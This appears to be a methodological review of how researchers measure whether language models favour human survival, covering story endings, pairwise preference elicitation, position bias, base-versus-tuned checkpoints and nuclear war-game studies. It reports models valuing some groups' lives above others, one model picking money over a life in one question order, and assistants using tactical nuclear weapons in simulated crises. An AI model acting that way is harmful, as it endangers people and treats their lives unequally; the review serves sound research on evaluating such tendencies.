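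Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, prompted gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story" for 236 nationalities. They collected 50 stories for each, or 11,800 in all. Nearly all had the same plot. The protagonist lives in or returns to a small town, finds it losing touch with its traditions, and solves the problem by organising a community event. The details vary by country, such as forest spirits in Norway and a festival of traditional dance in Ghana.

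The characters in these towns face little danger, so the stories can't show how gpt-4o-mini would resolve a catastrophe, only that it rarely invented one. A researcher who searched the stories for deaths would find few and might conclude that the model protects its characters, even though it rarely put them in danger. A survival count therefore has to start from prompts that contain a threat. The 11,800 stories also all come from one prompt sentence with a single word changed, and a different sentence might have produced a different plot.

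### Endings in newer models

In the largest comparison with more recent models, Russell and colleagues gave 10,272 prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, and compared the results with published short stories. Their list of features that separate human from model fiction does not include deaths, but several of the features concern how a story is resolved.

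The protagonist's own choices bring about the resolution in 69% of the model stories and 46% of the human ones. In an asteroid story, this would favour an ending where Ines repairs the interceptor over one where the asteroid misses by luck or hits despite her efforts. Understanding or acceptance resolves 47% of the model stories, compared with 27% of the human ones. That could favour endings where the asteroid hits, since a character can accept the end of the world. The human writers were more comfortable with ambiguous endings, so more of their stories would probably fall in the "unresolved" row.

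The models differed in ways that could affect a survival count. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the tidiest endings and also the bleakest settings, with 88% coded as bleak and oppressive. Events escalated less in Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories than in those from any other source, including human writers. GPT-5.4 more often left reconciliations ambiguous. Averaging all five models would hide these differences, so studies should report survival rates for each model.

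Other recent work points the same way but doesn't settle the question. Brei and colleagues found that models more often give a protagonist a settled conclusion, though the models they used were older and smaller. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes research in which ChatGPT and Gemini wrote about noncitizens. The models defaulted to a hero's journey with a positive mood and played down trauma and irregular status, even though real hardship was part of the subject. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measures how hard a story's ending is to predict, and gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 0.606, against 0.765 for fiction from the *New Yorker*. A predictable ending may still be a death, though, since most readers of a tragedy expect one.

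None of these comparisons can separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. *Narrative Flattening*, which studies how post-training changes fiction, comes closer to identifying the cause, as does research that traces stock characters to preference data, such as Hamilton and Mimno's *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026).

### Where the count can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to count a cheerful tone as survival. Software can score the mood of a text in seconds, while finding out who lives requires following the plot. A story's tone may not match its outcome. Nobody is left alive in Gemini Pro's serene sunspot story, and the grim bunker ending described earlier has survivors.

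A coder who is swayed by tone can create a false difference between model-written and human-written stories. Suppose that humanity survives in 70% of each, but the model writes its extinctions more gently. If the coder mistakes a third of those extinctions for survivals, the model's survival rate will appear to be 80%, and the whole 10-point gap will be an error. Random mistakes shrink real gaps instead. If a coder gets 10% of survivals and 10% of extinctions wrong in both groups, a true gap of 15 points will appear to be 12.

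Comparing a model's stories with the wrong genre of human stories can be misleading. Tian and colleagues used film plots, Russell and colleagues used stories from published anthologies, and *Spoiler Alert* used a literary magazine. If humanity survives more often in films than in literary stories, the same model could seem pessimistic compared with the films and optimistic compared with the magazine.

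Brei and colleagues controlled for genre by naming one of four genres in each prompt and comparing stories within it. That is the right design for testing whether a model spares more characters than a human thriller writer does. But it would miss any effect of the model's own choice of genre. When the prompt doesn't name one, a model may write a story about an asteroid as an adventure where a person would write horror. A study could include prompts both with and without a genre.

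A story can also stop before the outcome. Most disaster stories keep most people alive until near the end, so if a length limit cuts one off before the disaster strikes, a careless coder will record its characters as survivors. Brei and colleagues set the output limit to each model's maximum, and *Journey of ChatGPT from Prompts to Stories in Games* (2023) describes having ChatGPT continue until it reached an ending. If neither is possible, the researcher should discard stories that hit the limit and keep those that the writer chose to leave open.

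Cutting every story at the same length would bias the comparison. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached the major setback and the climax earlier in a story than human writers did, so a cut three quarters of the way through would remove more of the human outcomes than the model's. Counting every character still alive at the cut as a survivor would then overstate survival in the human stories.

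### A worked comparison

Suppose a researcher collects one model story and one human story for each of 200 prompts. All the counts below are invented.

| Outcome for humanity | Model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Averted threat | 92 | 58 |
| Rescue | 30 | 22 |
| Escape | 18 | 20 |
| Partial survival | 24 | 34 |
| Extinction | 26 | 42 |
| Unresolved | 10 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

If the first four rows count as survival, humanity survives in 164 of the model stories (82%) and 134 of the human ones (67%). The difference is 15 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval, treating the stories as independent, is:

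> (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two survival rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stories. The square root is 0.043, so the margin of error is 8.4 points and the interval runs from 6.6 to 23.4 points. The data are compatible with a small or large tendency towards survival, but not easily with none. The odds of survival are 2.2 times as high in the model's stories as in the human writers' stories, and odds are easier to compare across training stages.

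The result depends on how the unresolved stories are counted. The calculation so far treats them all as failures to survive, and human writers left more than twice as many stories unresolved as the model did. Leaving these stories out gives survival rates of 86% for the model and 76% for human writers, and the interval for the difference becomes 2.2 to 18.2 points. In the least favourable case, where every unresolved human story counts as a survival and no unresolved model story does, the difference is 3 points and the interval includes zero. A researcher should decide how to treat unresolved stories before looking at the results, and publish the full table so that readers can try the alternatives.

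The gap also depends on how survival is defined. If "partial survival" no longer counts, the rates are 70% for the model stories and 50% for the human ones, and the gap widens to 20 points. Most of the difference in this example comes from averted threats, which occur in 46% of the model stories and 29% of the human ones. Rescues from disasters that do happen are hardly more common in the invented model's stories than in the human ones.

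Using fewer prompts would weaken the result. Suppose the same totals came from 20 prompts, with ten model stories and ten human stories for each. If *m* is the number of stories per prompt and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between outcomes for the same prompt, the variance of each survival rate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten stories and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 200 stories give about as much precision as 54 independent ones. The margin nearly doubles, to 16 points, and the interval runs from −1 to 31.

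That calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because both groups answered the same prompts and part of the variation cancels out. Resampling whole prompts many times and recalculating the difference each time accounts for both effects. Russell and colleagues resampled by prompt to calculate the intervals for their own results.

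## Asking models which outcome they prefer and which they expect

A story's ending has to suit the story, so it may not show which outcome a model prefers. Researchers usually measure preferences by asking the model to choose between two outcomes, such as an asteroid missing the Earth and a gift of $1 million. This also saves them from reading large numbers of stories and deciding which characters count as alive. But the model's choice can depend on which outcome is listed first and on whether it expects the other to happen anyway.

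### How *Utility Engineering* ranks outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, turned such choices into a score for every outcome on a long list. They used 500 short descriptions, ranging from the gift of a kayak to a fall in global poverty, and tested 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The procedure had five steps:

1. The researchers presented two outcomes as options A and B, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the answer.
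2. They usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.
3. They swapped the two outcomes, asked again and pooled the answers. If a model picked the asteroid's miss nine times out of ten as option A and seven times out of ten as option B, the pooled figure would be 80%.
4. They fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model favours it.
5. They used the fitted utilities to choose the next pairs. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, a program concentrated on outcomes with similar utilities and few comparisons so far, then repeated the fit.

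The fit uses a Thurstonian model, in which an outcome's utility varies around a mean from one question to the next:

> P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

P is the probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y. The outcomes' utilities have means μₓ and μᵧ and variances σₓ² and σᵧ². Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. If the asteroid's miss has a mean utility of 2, the money has a mean utility of 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the miss 84% of the time.

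One list of utilities can summarise a model's choices only if those choices are reasonably consistent. If a model preferred outcome A to B, B to C and C to A, the three could not be ranked. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, and that the fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. These results show that the largest models' answers follow a ranking, but not where the ranking came from.

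### What it found about lives

To compare lives, the researchers gave the models outcomes in which different numbers of people from different groups survive a terminal illness. They then fitted a curve for each group:

> U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

N is the number of people saved, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants fitted to the group. Doubling the number of people saved adds 0.69a to the utility, whether the number goes from ten to twenty or from one million to two million. With a = 1 and b = 0, saving one person has a utility of 0, saving a thousand has 6.9 and saving a million has 13.8. A model that followed this curve and maximised expected utility would be indifferent between saving a thousand people for certain and a coin toss between saving one and saving a million, even though the coin toss saves 500 times as many people on average.

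Mazeika and colleagues used the curves to calculate how many lives in one group had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, they report that about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. These rates are sensitive to small differences in utility. If two groups have the same a, the rate is *e* raised to the difference in b divided by a, so a difference of 2.3a gives a rate of ten to one.

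The results provide little evidence about human survival. The paper prints 20 of the 500 outcomes as examples. One is "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation", but none is human extinction. The curve for lives doesn't cover extinction either, because it comes from saving patients and the logarithm is undefined when N is zero. The 50 outcomes that Trhlik and colleagues used are more useful here because they include mass extinction.

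### What happens to the people who aren't chosen

An independent re-run of the lives experiment, using the original code, found that the option in which a person survives an illness doesn't make clear what happens to that person if the model picks the other option. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, had a 68% chance of choosing $30 over saving one person who would otherwise die. When asked for a reason, it described how it would benefit from the money and did not mention that the person would die. When the re-run reversed the two options, the model chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time.

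This reversal is itself weak evidence. The lead researcher of the original study replied that when he used the same prompt, the model chose the life more than 95% of the time. In further re-runs with identical requests, the model sometimes chose the money about 60% of the time and sometimes chose the life about 90% of the time. Both sides agreed that the money came near the bottom of the final ranking. The reversal shows how unreliable it can be to ask one question with the options in one order, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini would let someone die for $30.

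Changing the wording had a clearer effect. In the re-run, each option stated who lives and who dies, to rule out the reading that the other group would survive anyway.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Original wording | Both fates stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the differences between them shrank. The gap between American and Japanese lives fell by about 70% on the logarithmic scale. The lead researcher replied that the original question was meant to make the model compare pieces of news against an assumed baseline, and that spelling out the alternative describes different states of the world. He also reported that the exchange rates came much closer to one when the model reasoned before answering.

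A question about rescue can measure the wrong thing if the model compares the options as pieces of news. "A hundred thousand people survive an asteroid strike" is good news about the survivors, but it also implies that an asteroid has struck. A model that prefers news about a kayak may only be rejecting the strike, even if it values the survivors. A larger rescue can also imply a larger disaster, which would make the model seem to value extra survivors less than it does. A better question would describe the strike first, then state who lives and who dies in each option.

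Mazeika and colleagues tested other changes to the question. They translated it into six other languages, added typing errors, replaced the letters A and B with other labels, and asked which option the model would "select" instead of "prefer". GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these versions. But none of the rewordings they describe specifies whether the unchosen event still happens. A correlation across hundreds of very different outcomes can also stay high while the gap between two similar outcomes shrinks considerably.

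### What averaging over both orders hides

Suppose a model chooses rescue over a catastrophe 95% of the time when rescue is listed first and 35% of the time when it is listed second. The average of 65% suggests a moderate preference for rescue but doesn't show the 60-point effect of position. A model that chose rescue 65% of the time in either position would have the same average.

Even the average depends on how it is calculated. The odds of choosing rescue are 19 in the first position and 0.54 in the second. Their geometric mean is 3.2, equivalent to a rate of 76%, whereas averaging the percentages gives 65%. The two methods would agree if position had no effect. With ten answers in each order, the 95% margin of error for a 60-point position effect would be about 33 points. With a hundred in each order, it would be about 10 points.

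The same figures could also come from 100 different pairs of outcomes, each asked once in each order. The model might choose rescue in both orders for 35 pairs, the catastrophe in both orders for 5, and whichever option came first for the remaining 60. It would choose rescue in 88% of the pairs where its choice didn't depend on order. Reporting only "65%" would leave out both the strong preference in some pairs and the lack of a stable one in the others.

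Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging answers over both orders because a model without a preference still has to give an answer, and may always answer "A". In their example, GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and picked option A in both orders. It picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging turns the answers about $3,000 into an even split, which is correct if GPT-4o is indifferent. Across many models, utilities fitted to averaged answers also predicted new choices better than utilities fitted to one order.

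The second argument is weaker than the first. Averaging over both orders cancels any consistent bias towards one position, so the fit should improve whether or not the bias reflects indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers better support for the indifference reading, because it finds that position bias is concentrated in choices where the two options have similar utilities.

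Position can also obscure a real preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses experiments in which models chose between two texts. Across 27 runs, the models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, position decided 72% of the pairs. The model-written description won 83% of the pairs that position didn't decide but only 63% of all trials, so averaging made a strong preference look modest. Position bias can also vary between runs. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

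The difficulty is worst when the average is close to 50%. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), researchers had to leave DeepSeek out of one analysis of moral dilemmas because it kept choosing the option in the same position. In a small test of taste, with tasks such as choosing a name for a café, Claude Opus's answers were split almost evenly, and the researchers could not tell whether it was indifferent or choosing by position.

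Varying the stakes, as in the car example, can help distinguish these explanations. If a model picks the first option whether the asteroid's miss is paired with $1 million or a pencil, indifference is an unlikely explanation. If it chooses by position only when the options describe similar rescues, indifference is more plausible.

Averaging the results from both option orders seems adequate for ranking a long list of outcomes. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), reversing the order changed the winner in about 9% of comparisons, but the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.98. Averaging is a poor way to measure how strongly a model prefers survival to one particular alternative, so readers need the rate from each order for that.

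If the first option is always A, a bias towards that letter looks the same as a bias towards the first position. *GYROval* (2026) cites research in which 43 models favoured A even when researchers randomised the order of the options. According to *GYROval*, telling a model that the order is random doesn't remove the bias, and neither does having it reason first.

### Do these preferences come from human text?

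If models learned their preferences from human writing, their choices should resemble people's. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's choices with those of a broadly representative sample of Americans. The model and the participants read pairs of stories about completed lives and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships and cause of death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death, which ranged from 60 to 90. The analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

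GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's correlation with a person was 0.33 when it answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first, equivalent to about 66% and 68% agreement.

This doesn't mean that the model predicts people's preferences better than they can themselves. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice only 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 was much more consistent. People also disagree with one another. If 80% of them prefer one life, a model that always chooses it will agree with 80% of people, while two people picked at random will agree only 68% of the time. After adjusting for both effects, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and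 92% when it reasoned first.

The study also compared how people and GPT-5.4 traded income for longer life. When the model answered directly, it valued extra years relative to income about 45% more than people did, though this difference could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it valued them more than twice as much as people did, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may therefore favour survival more than people do, but only in a limited sense, because everyone in the stories eventually dies.

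The order of the stories also affected these choices. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, order affected its choices about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. A preliminary check with GPT-4o supports the idea that order matters most when a model has no clear preference. Swapping the stories changed its probabilities by about 11 percentage points on average when it was at least 80% certain, and by 28 points when it was less than 60% certain.

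The resemblance to people is consistent with GPT-5.4 having learned from human text. It can't have memorised the survey's results, because the researchers questioned it before publishing them. However, GPT-5.4 is post-trained, and post-training also uses human judgements, so it too could have taught the model which lives people prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues left out base models because those models may not answer such questions consistently, and the study leaves open how much post-training contributes. The researchers also prompted GPT-5.4 to answer as an adult American, so the study measures how well it predicts Americans' choices, which may differ from the choices it makes without an assigned role.

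Mazeika and colleagues' evidence has a similar gap. They found that larger models had more similar utilities and tentatively attributed this to overlapping pretraining data, but they tested only chat models. They also showed that post-training can change these answers. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on about 10,000 choices by a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73% to 91%.

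An older survey gives some reason to suspect post-training. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) reports tests of 28 models from 2023 on about 1,400 dilemmas. Most models were uncertain when neither action was clearly right, as when a dying mother asks for help to end her life. But four large commercial models with extensive training on human preferences gave firm, similar answers. Shi and Scherrer suggest that the preference training may be responsible. They also suspect pretraining in some cases. For example, 11 of the 28 models chose to fake a foul in basketball, perhaps because the text they learned from contains many such fouls. Neither suggestion comes from comparing a model before and after training.

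### Why a low forecast is not a wish for survival

Asking a model to forecast extinction is different from asking which outcome it prefers. In the survey that put the risk from AI at a median of 10%, Kauk asked models for a probability, a 90% range, the most likely cause and a short explanation, but did not ask which outcome they preferred.

Expected utility keeps the two apart:

> expected utility = p · U(extinction) + (1 − p) · U(survival)

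The forecast is the probability p, and the preference is the difference between the two utilities. Either can change without the other. A model indifferent to human survival might still put the chance of extinction at 1%, because no asteroid is approaching.

Kauk's results illustrate the danger of confusing what models prefer with what they expect. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models that cost $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those that cost $16. If low estimates reflected a preference for survival, cheaper models would have a stronger preference for it than expensive ones. A difference in ability or training is a more plausible explanation. The amount of reasoning barely changed the estimates, though the upper end of the models' ranges was 2.7 points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at medium.

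Forecasts don't show which stage of training is responsible either. Estimates from models released since March 2026 varied less than those from earlier models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 5.5. Kauk notes that this could be because newer models share more training data, including published estimates, or because they went through similar alignment training.

A researcher could test for optimism by changing the evidence. Different versions of the prompt could say that astronomers put the chance of an impact at 1%, 20% or 80%. The forecast should follow these figures, while the preference for survival should stay the same. If a model's forecasts stayed well below the stated odds, its expectations would be favouring survival. Asking separately for the probability that humanity survives would also help, because the two answers should add up to 100%. Kauk used only one wording,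 in English.

### Refusals and neutral answers

Some models decline to choose. Suppose a researcher asks an assistant 200 questions, and it chooses rescue in 105, chooses catastrophe in 35 and refuses to answer 60. It chose rescue in 75% of the questions it answered, but if it had answered all 200, the rate could have been anywhere from 52.5% to 82.5%. If its base model answers every question and chooses rescue 65% of the time, post-training seems to add 10 points when the researcher ignores refusals, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 17.5.

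Forcing an answer doesn't solve this. In a small test with twelve tasks, when GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 could answer freely, they often refused to choose between harmful options, such as designing a deadly virus and sabotaging nuclear plants. When the format forced a choice, each task's score kept its sign, but some scores changed considerably in size. Forced answers can therefore produce a precise score for a choice the model would normally refuse to make.

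Refusals also differ from technical failures. Of Kauk's 3,330 requests, 110 produced no valid answer. Of these, 70 failed for technical reasons, 36 returned replies with no usable data, and 4 had missing or invalid values. These categories don't show how many replies were refusals. That hardly matters when 97% of requests produce a valid answer, but it would matter in a survey where a third did not.

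A "no preference" option lets a model express indifference without choosing a letter at random, but its position needs to vary too. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on social bias questions with three answer options, moving each option through every position. On 7.8% of questions, the model switched between answering and abstaining solely because the order changed. These switches mostly cancelled out, so using a fixed order misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.2 points.

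### A checklist for a sound question

Shi and Scherrer provide a useful template. They asked every question in three wordings, with the answer options in both orders. They separately measured certainty, which is how reliably a model repeats its answer to one version of a question, and consistency, which is how well its answers agree across versions. A model that always picks the first option has high certainty and low consistency.

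A researcher testing for a preference for survival should:

- Ask every question in both orders and publish both rates next to the average.
- Vary the letters separately from the order, so that A sometimes labels the second option.
- Use several wordings, including one without letters, and reverse any yes-or-no question, because models can lean towards "no" or towards inaction.
- State in each option who lives and who dies, so that the model can't assume the unchosen rescue will happen anyway.
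- Include trivial alternatives to survival as well as serious ones, to distinguish indifference from a habit of choosing one position.
- Offer a neutral option in some versions, and rotate its position.
- Count refusals, neutral answers, unusable replies and technical failures separately, and show how far the result could change if the refusals had been choices.
- Ask for forecasts in a separate conversation, so that an estimate of the danger doesn't influence the choice.
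- Keep the language the same for every model. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, translating 18 dilemmas into English reversed between two and six of a model's choices.

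## Comparing a model before and after post-training

The most direct way to find which stage of training gave a model a tendency is to set the same task for several checkpoints of that model. Testing only the finished assistant can't show this, because every stage has already shaped its answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity survives an asteroid in 62% of stories by a base model and 93% of stories by the assistant built on it. The two have the same architecture, size and pretraining text, so these can't explain the gap, as any of them could if a researcher compared the assistant with another company's base model.

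### Running the comparison

The first and last checkpoints show the total effect of post-training, and the ones in between show when it happened. Suppose the survival rate rises from 62% in the base model to 80% after SFT, 92% after DPO and 93% after a final round of reinforcement learning. SFT had the largest effect in percentage points, adding 18 compared with 12 for DPO, but DPO had a slightly larger effect on the odds, multiplying them by 2.9 compared with 2.5 for SFT.

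Every checkpoint should get the same story openings and settings. The researcher can then compare checkpoints prompt by prompt, which removes the variation between hopeful and hopeless scenarios. Olmo 3's public checkpoints make this possible.

### What post-training did to Olmo's stories

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, ran this kind of comparison on fiction. They used four checkpoints from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 line: the base model, and the models after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. They took 3,023 stories from the *New Yorker*, 230 from a guided writing workshop and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences, and each checkpoint wrote five continuations from every cut. They compared these with the human author's own ending, so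 the human and model texts always shared an opening.

The study measured three properties of the continuations:

- **Thematic unevenness.** A program represents the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers and measures the distance between neighbouring sentences. Unevenness is the standard deviation of those distances divided by their mean. It is high in a story that lingers on one subject and then jumps to another, and low in one that moves in equal steps.
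- **Emotion.** A classifier gives each sentence one of 28 labels, which the researchers grouped into families such as conflict and warmth.
- **Variety of style.** A second program represents how a sentence is written, whatever its subject, and the researchers measured how much the continuations differed from one another.

On the *New Yorker* stories, thematic unevenness was 8.0% below the human level in the base model, 15.1% below after SFT and 22.2% below after DPO. The last stage, reinforcement learning, left it unchanged. The emotions changed more, as these percentages of sentences show:

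| Emotion family | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (such as anger and disgust) | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth (such as love and joy) | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
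| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The base model's writing had far more conflict and surprise than human writing. Post-training replaced these with neutral narration, leaving the final model's writing with far less of both than human writing.

Li and colleagues did not record who lived or died, so these figures can't show whether post-training makes survival more common. They also don't show a move towards happy endings. The final model wrote slightly fewer warm sentences than the human writers, and more sad and fearful ones. If post-training had mainly taught the model to be pleasant, it should have written more warm sentences than they did. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the labels describe individual sentences and not how the story turned out. A sentence reporting that an asteroid struck can be just as neutral as one reporting that it missed.

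One of the paper's examples happens to involve a rescue. In a StoryStar story, two beings that live in the atmosphere debate whether to intervene in a human crisis. In the human author's continuation, one proposes to "save an intelligent species from extinction". The final model's version reads, "We save ourselves, and them." Both favour rescue, but conflict and surprise account for 43% of the sentences in the human version and 11% in the model's. A single example can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a story's emotion can change while its outcome stays the same.

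When the researchers compared the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote from the same opening, variation in style fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT and 37% after DPO, and was 43% in the final model. Most of the narrowing therefore happened during preference optimisation, the stage at which a reward for familiar text would act. Hamilton and Mimno's work fits this, since it traces recurring names and settings in model stories to preference data. This suggests looking for a change in endings at the same stage, but outcomes may not follow style. A model could write every story in the same voice and still have half its characters die.

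Post-training also made the model less responsive to the source of the story opening. Conflict and surprise made up 41% of the sentences in the human *New Yorker* endings and 23% in the StoryStar ones. In the final model's versions, that share varied by only 3.3 points across the three sources. If survival follows the same pattern, an assistant would save people at much the same rate whether the opening came from a thriller or a literary magazine. The difference between its survival rate and that of human writers would then vary by genre, so a survival study should report results separately for several genres.

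The tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 all showed less conflict and surprise than their base versions on all three sources. The size of the drop varied considerably. For Llama, it was 33 points on the *New Yorker* stories but only 1.4 on StoryStar.

The base model's row in the table may be unreliable. Li and colleagues sampled every checkpoint at a temperature of 1.2, which affects a base model more than an assistant. On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's continuations averaged about 500 words but only 12 sentences, or roughly 41 words per sentence, compared with a human average of about 16. Such long sentences suggest that some of the text was run-on or incoherent, and the classifier may have labelled incoherent text as conflict. The changes from SFT onwards are more reliable, since those checkpoints wrote continuations of similar length.

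### How a preference for inaction can prevent a rescue

Post-training may also change which actions a model recommends, and some of those changes would lead to more deaths. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in four studies. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set a moral rule against the benefits of breaking it.

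Cheung and colleagues found that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people did. This preference, known as omission bias, appeared again in a second study with 490 participants. In that study, unlike people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" endorsed the opposite action.

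Omission bias and altruism can affect a survival count in opposite directions. Imagine that an asteroid is heading for a city of a million people, and Ines can deflect it only onto a village of two hundred. A model with a strong omission bias would recommend leaving it alone, and the city would be destroyed. It might give that answer even if it placed a high value on human life, because it treats killing as worse than letting die. If Ines could instead save the city only by flying the interceptor herself and dying, an altruistic model would recommend that she do it, and the city would survive.

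The bias towards "no" is purely about wording, but it can look like an effect of training. Suppose a base model recommends launching the interceptor 60% of the time however the question is phrased, and fine-tuning adds only a 15-point lean towards "no".

| Question | Base model recommends launch | Tuned model recommends launch |
|---|---|---|
| "Should Ines launch?" | 60% | 45% |
| "Should Ines stay on the ground?" | 60% | 75% |
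| Average | 60% | 60% |

A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that fine-tuning made the model less willing to save the city, and one who asked only the second would conclude the reverse. Its average willingness hasn't changed. (All these figures are invented.)

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that the biases, including the preference for inaction, probably come from fine-tuning models to work as chatbots. The comparison doesn't show which stage of post-training is responsible, because turning a model into a chatbot usually involves both SFT and preference optimisation. If the conclusion is right, post-training could lower the rate of rescue in some dilemmas while raising it in stories.

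### Nuclear war games

In a nuclear crisis, doing nothing often keeps people alive, so a model that is merely biased towards inaction would look like one that favours saving lives. Distinguishing the two requires a second test in which inaction kills people, such as the asteroid and the city.

The best-known war game to include a base model is now mainly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight invented nations over 14 turns, with one model playing all eight. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations in each of three scenarios, using GPT-4, its base model and three other tuned models of the time.

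| Model, in the scenario with no initial attack | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |

GPT-4 launched no nuclear weapons in any of the three scenarios, while its base model launched them in about 7% of its actions in each. The base model once explained an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." This is the clearest evidence that a tuned model avoids catastrophe where its base model doesn't. But a player choosing at random from 27 actions would pick any given one 3.7% of the time, so the base model's rate is less than twice chance. It may have failed to distinguish nuclear war from the other options rather than favoured it.

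Tuning didn't guarantee restraint either. GPT-3.5's escalation score, which weights actions by their severity, was slightly higher than the GPT-4 base model's. Two of the tuned models occasionally used nuclear weapons, and without results from their base models we can't tell whether tuning had made them more careful. The GPT-4 base model could process less text at once, so Rivera and colleagues gave it a shorter prompt that left out the history of past actions. They report that changes to the prompt made no significant difference in separate tests, but the two versions of GPT-4 were still not tested under exactly the same conditions.

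More recent studies test much more capable models, but only after post-training. In Payne's 21 simulated crises, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the simulation's accident rule had raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. Claude threatened all-out nuclear war in 64% of its games but never reached it.

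No model made a concession, and the mildest action any of them chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. These assistants usually stopped short of destroying the world, but they accepted a large risk of it to avoid losing.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded to 76 crisis scenarios by choosing one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. They answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it. The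 models threatened nuclear force more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

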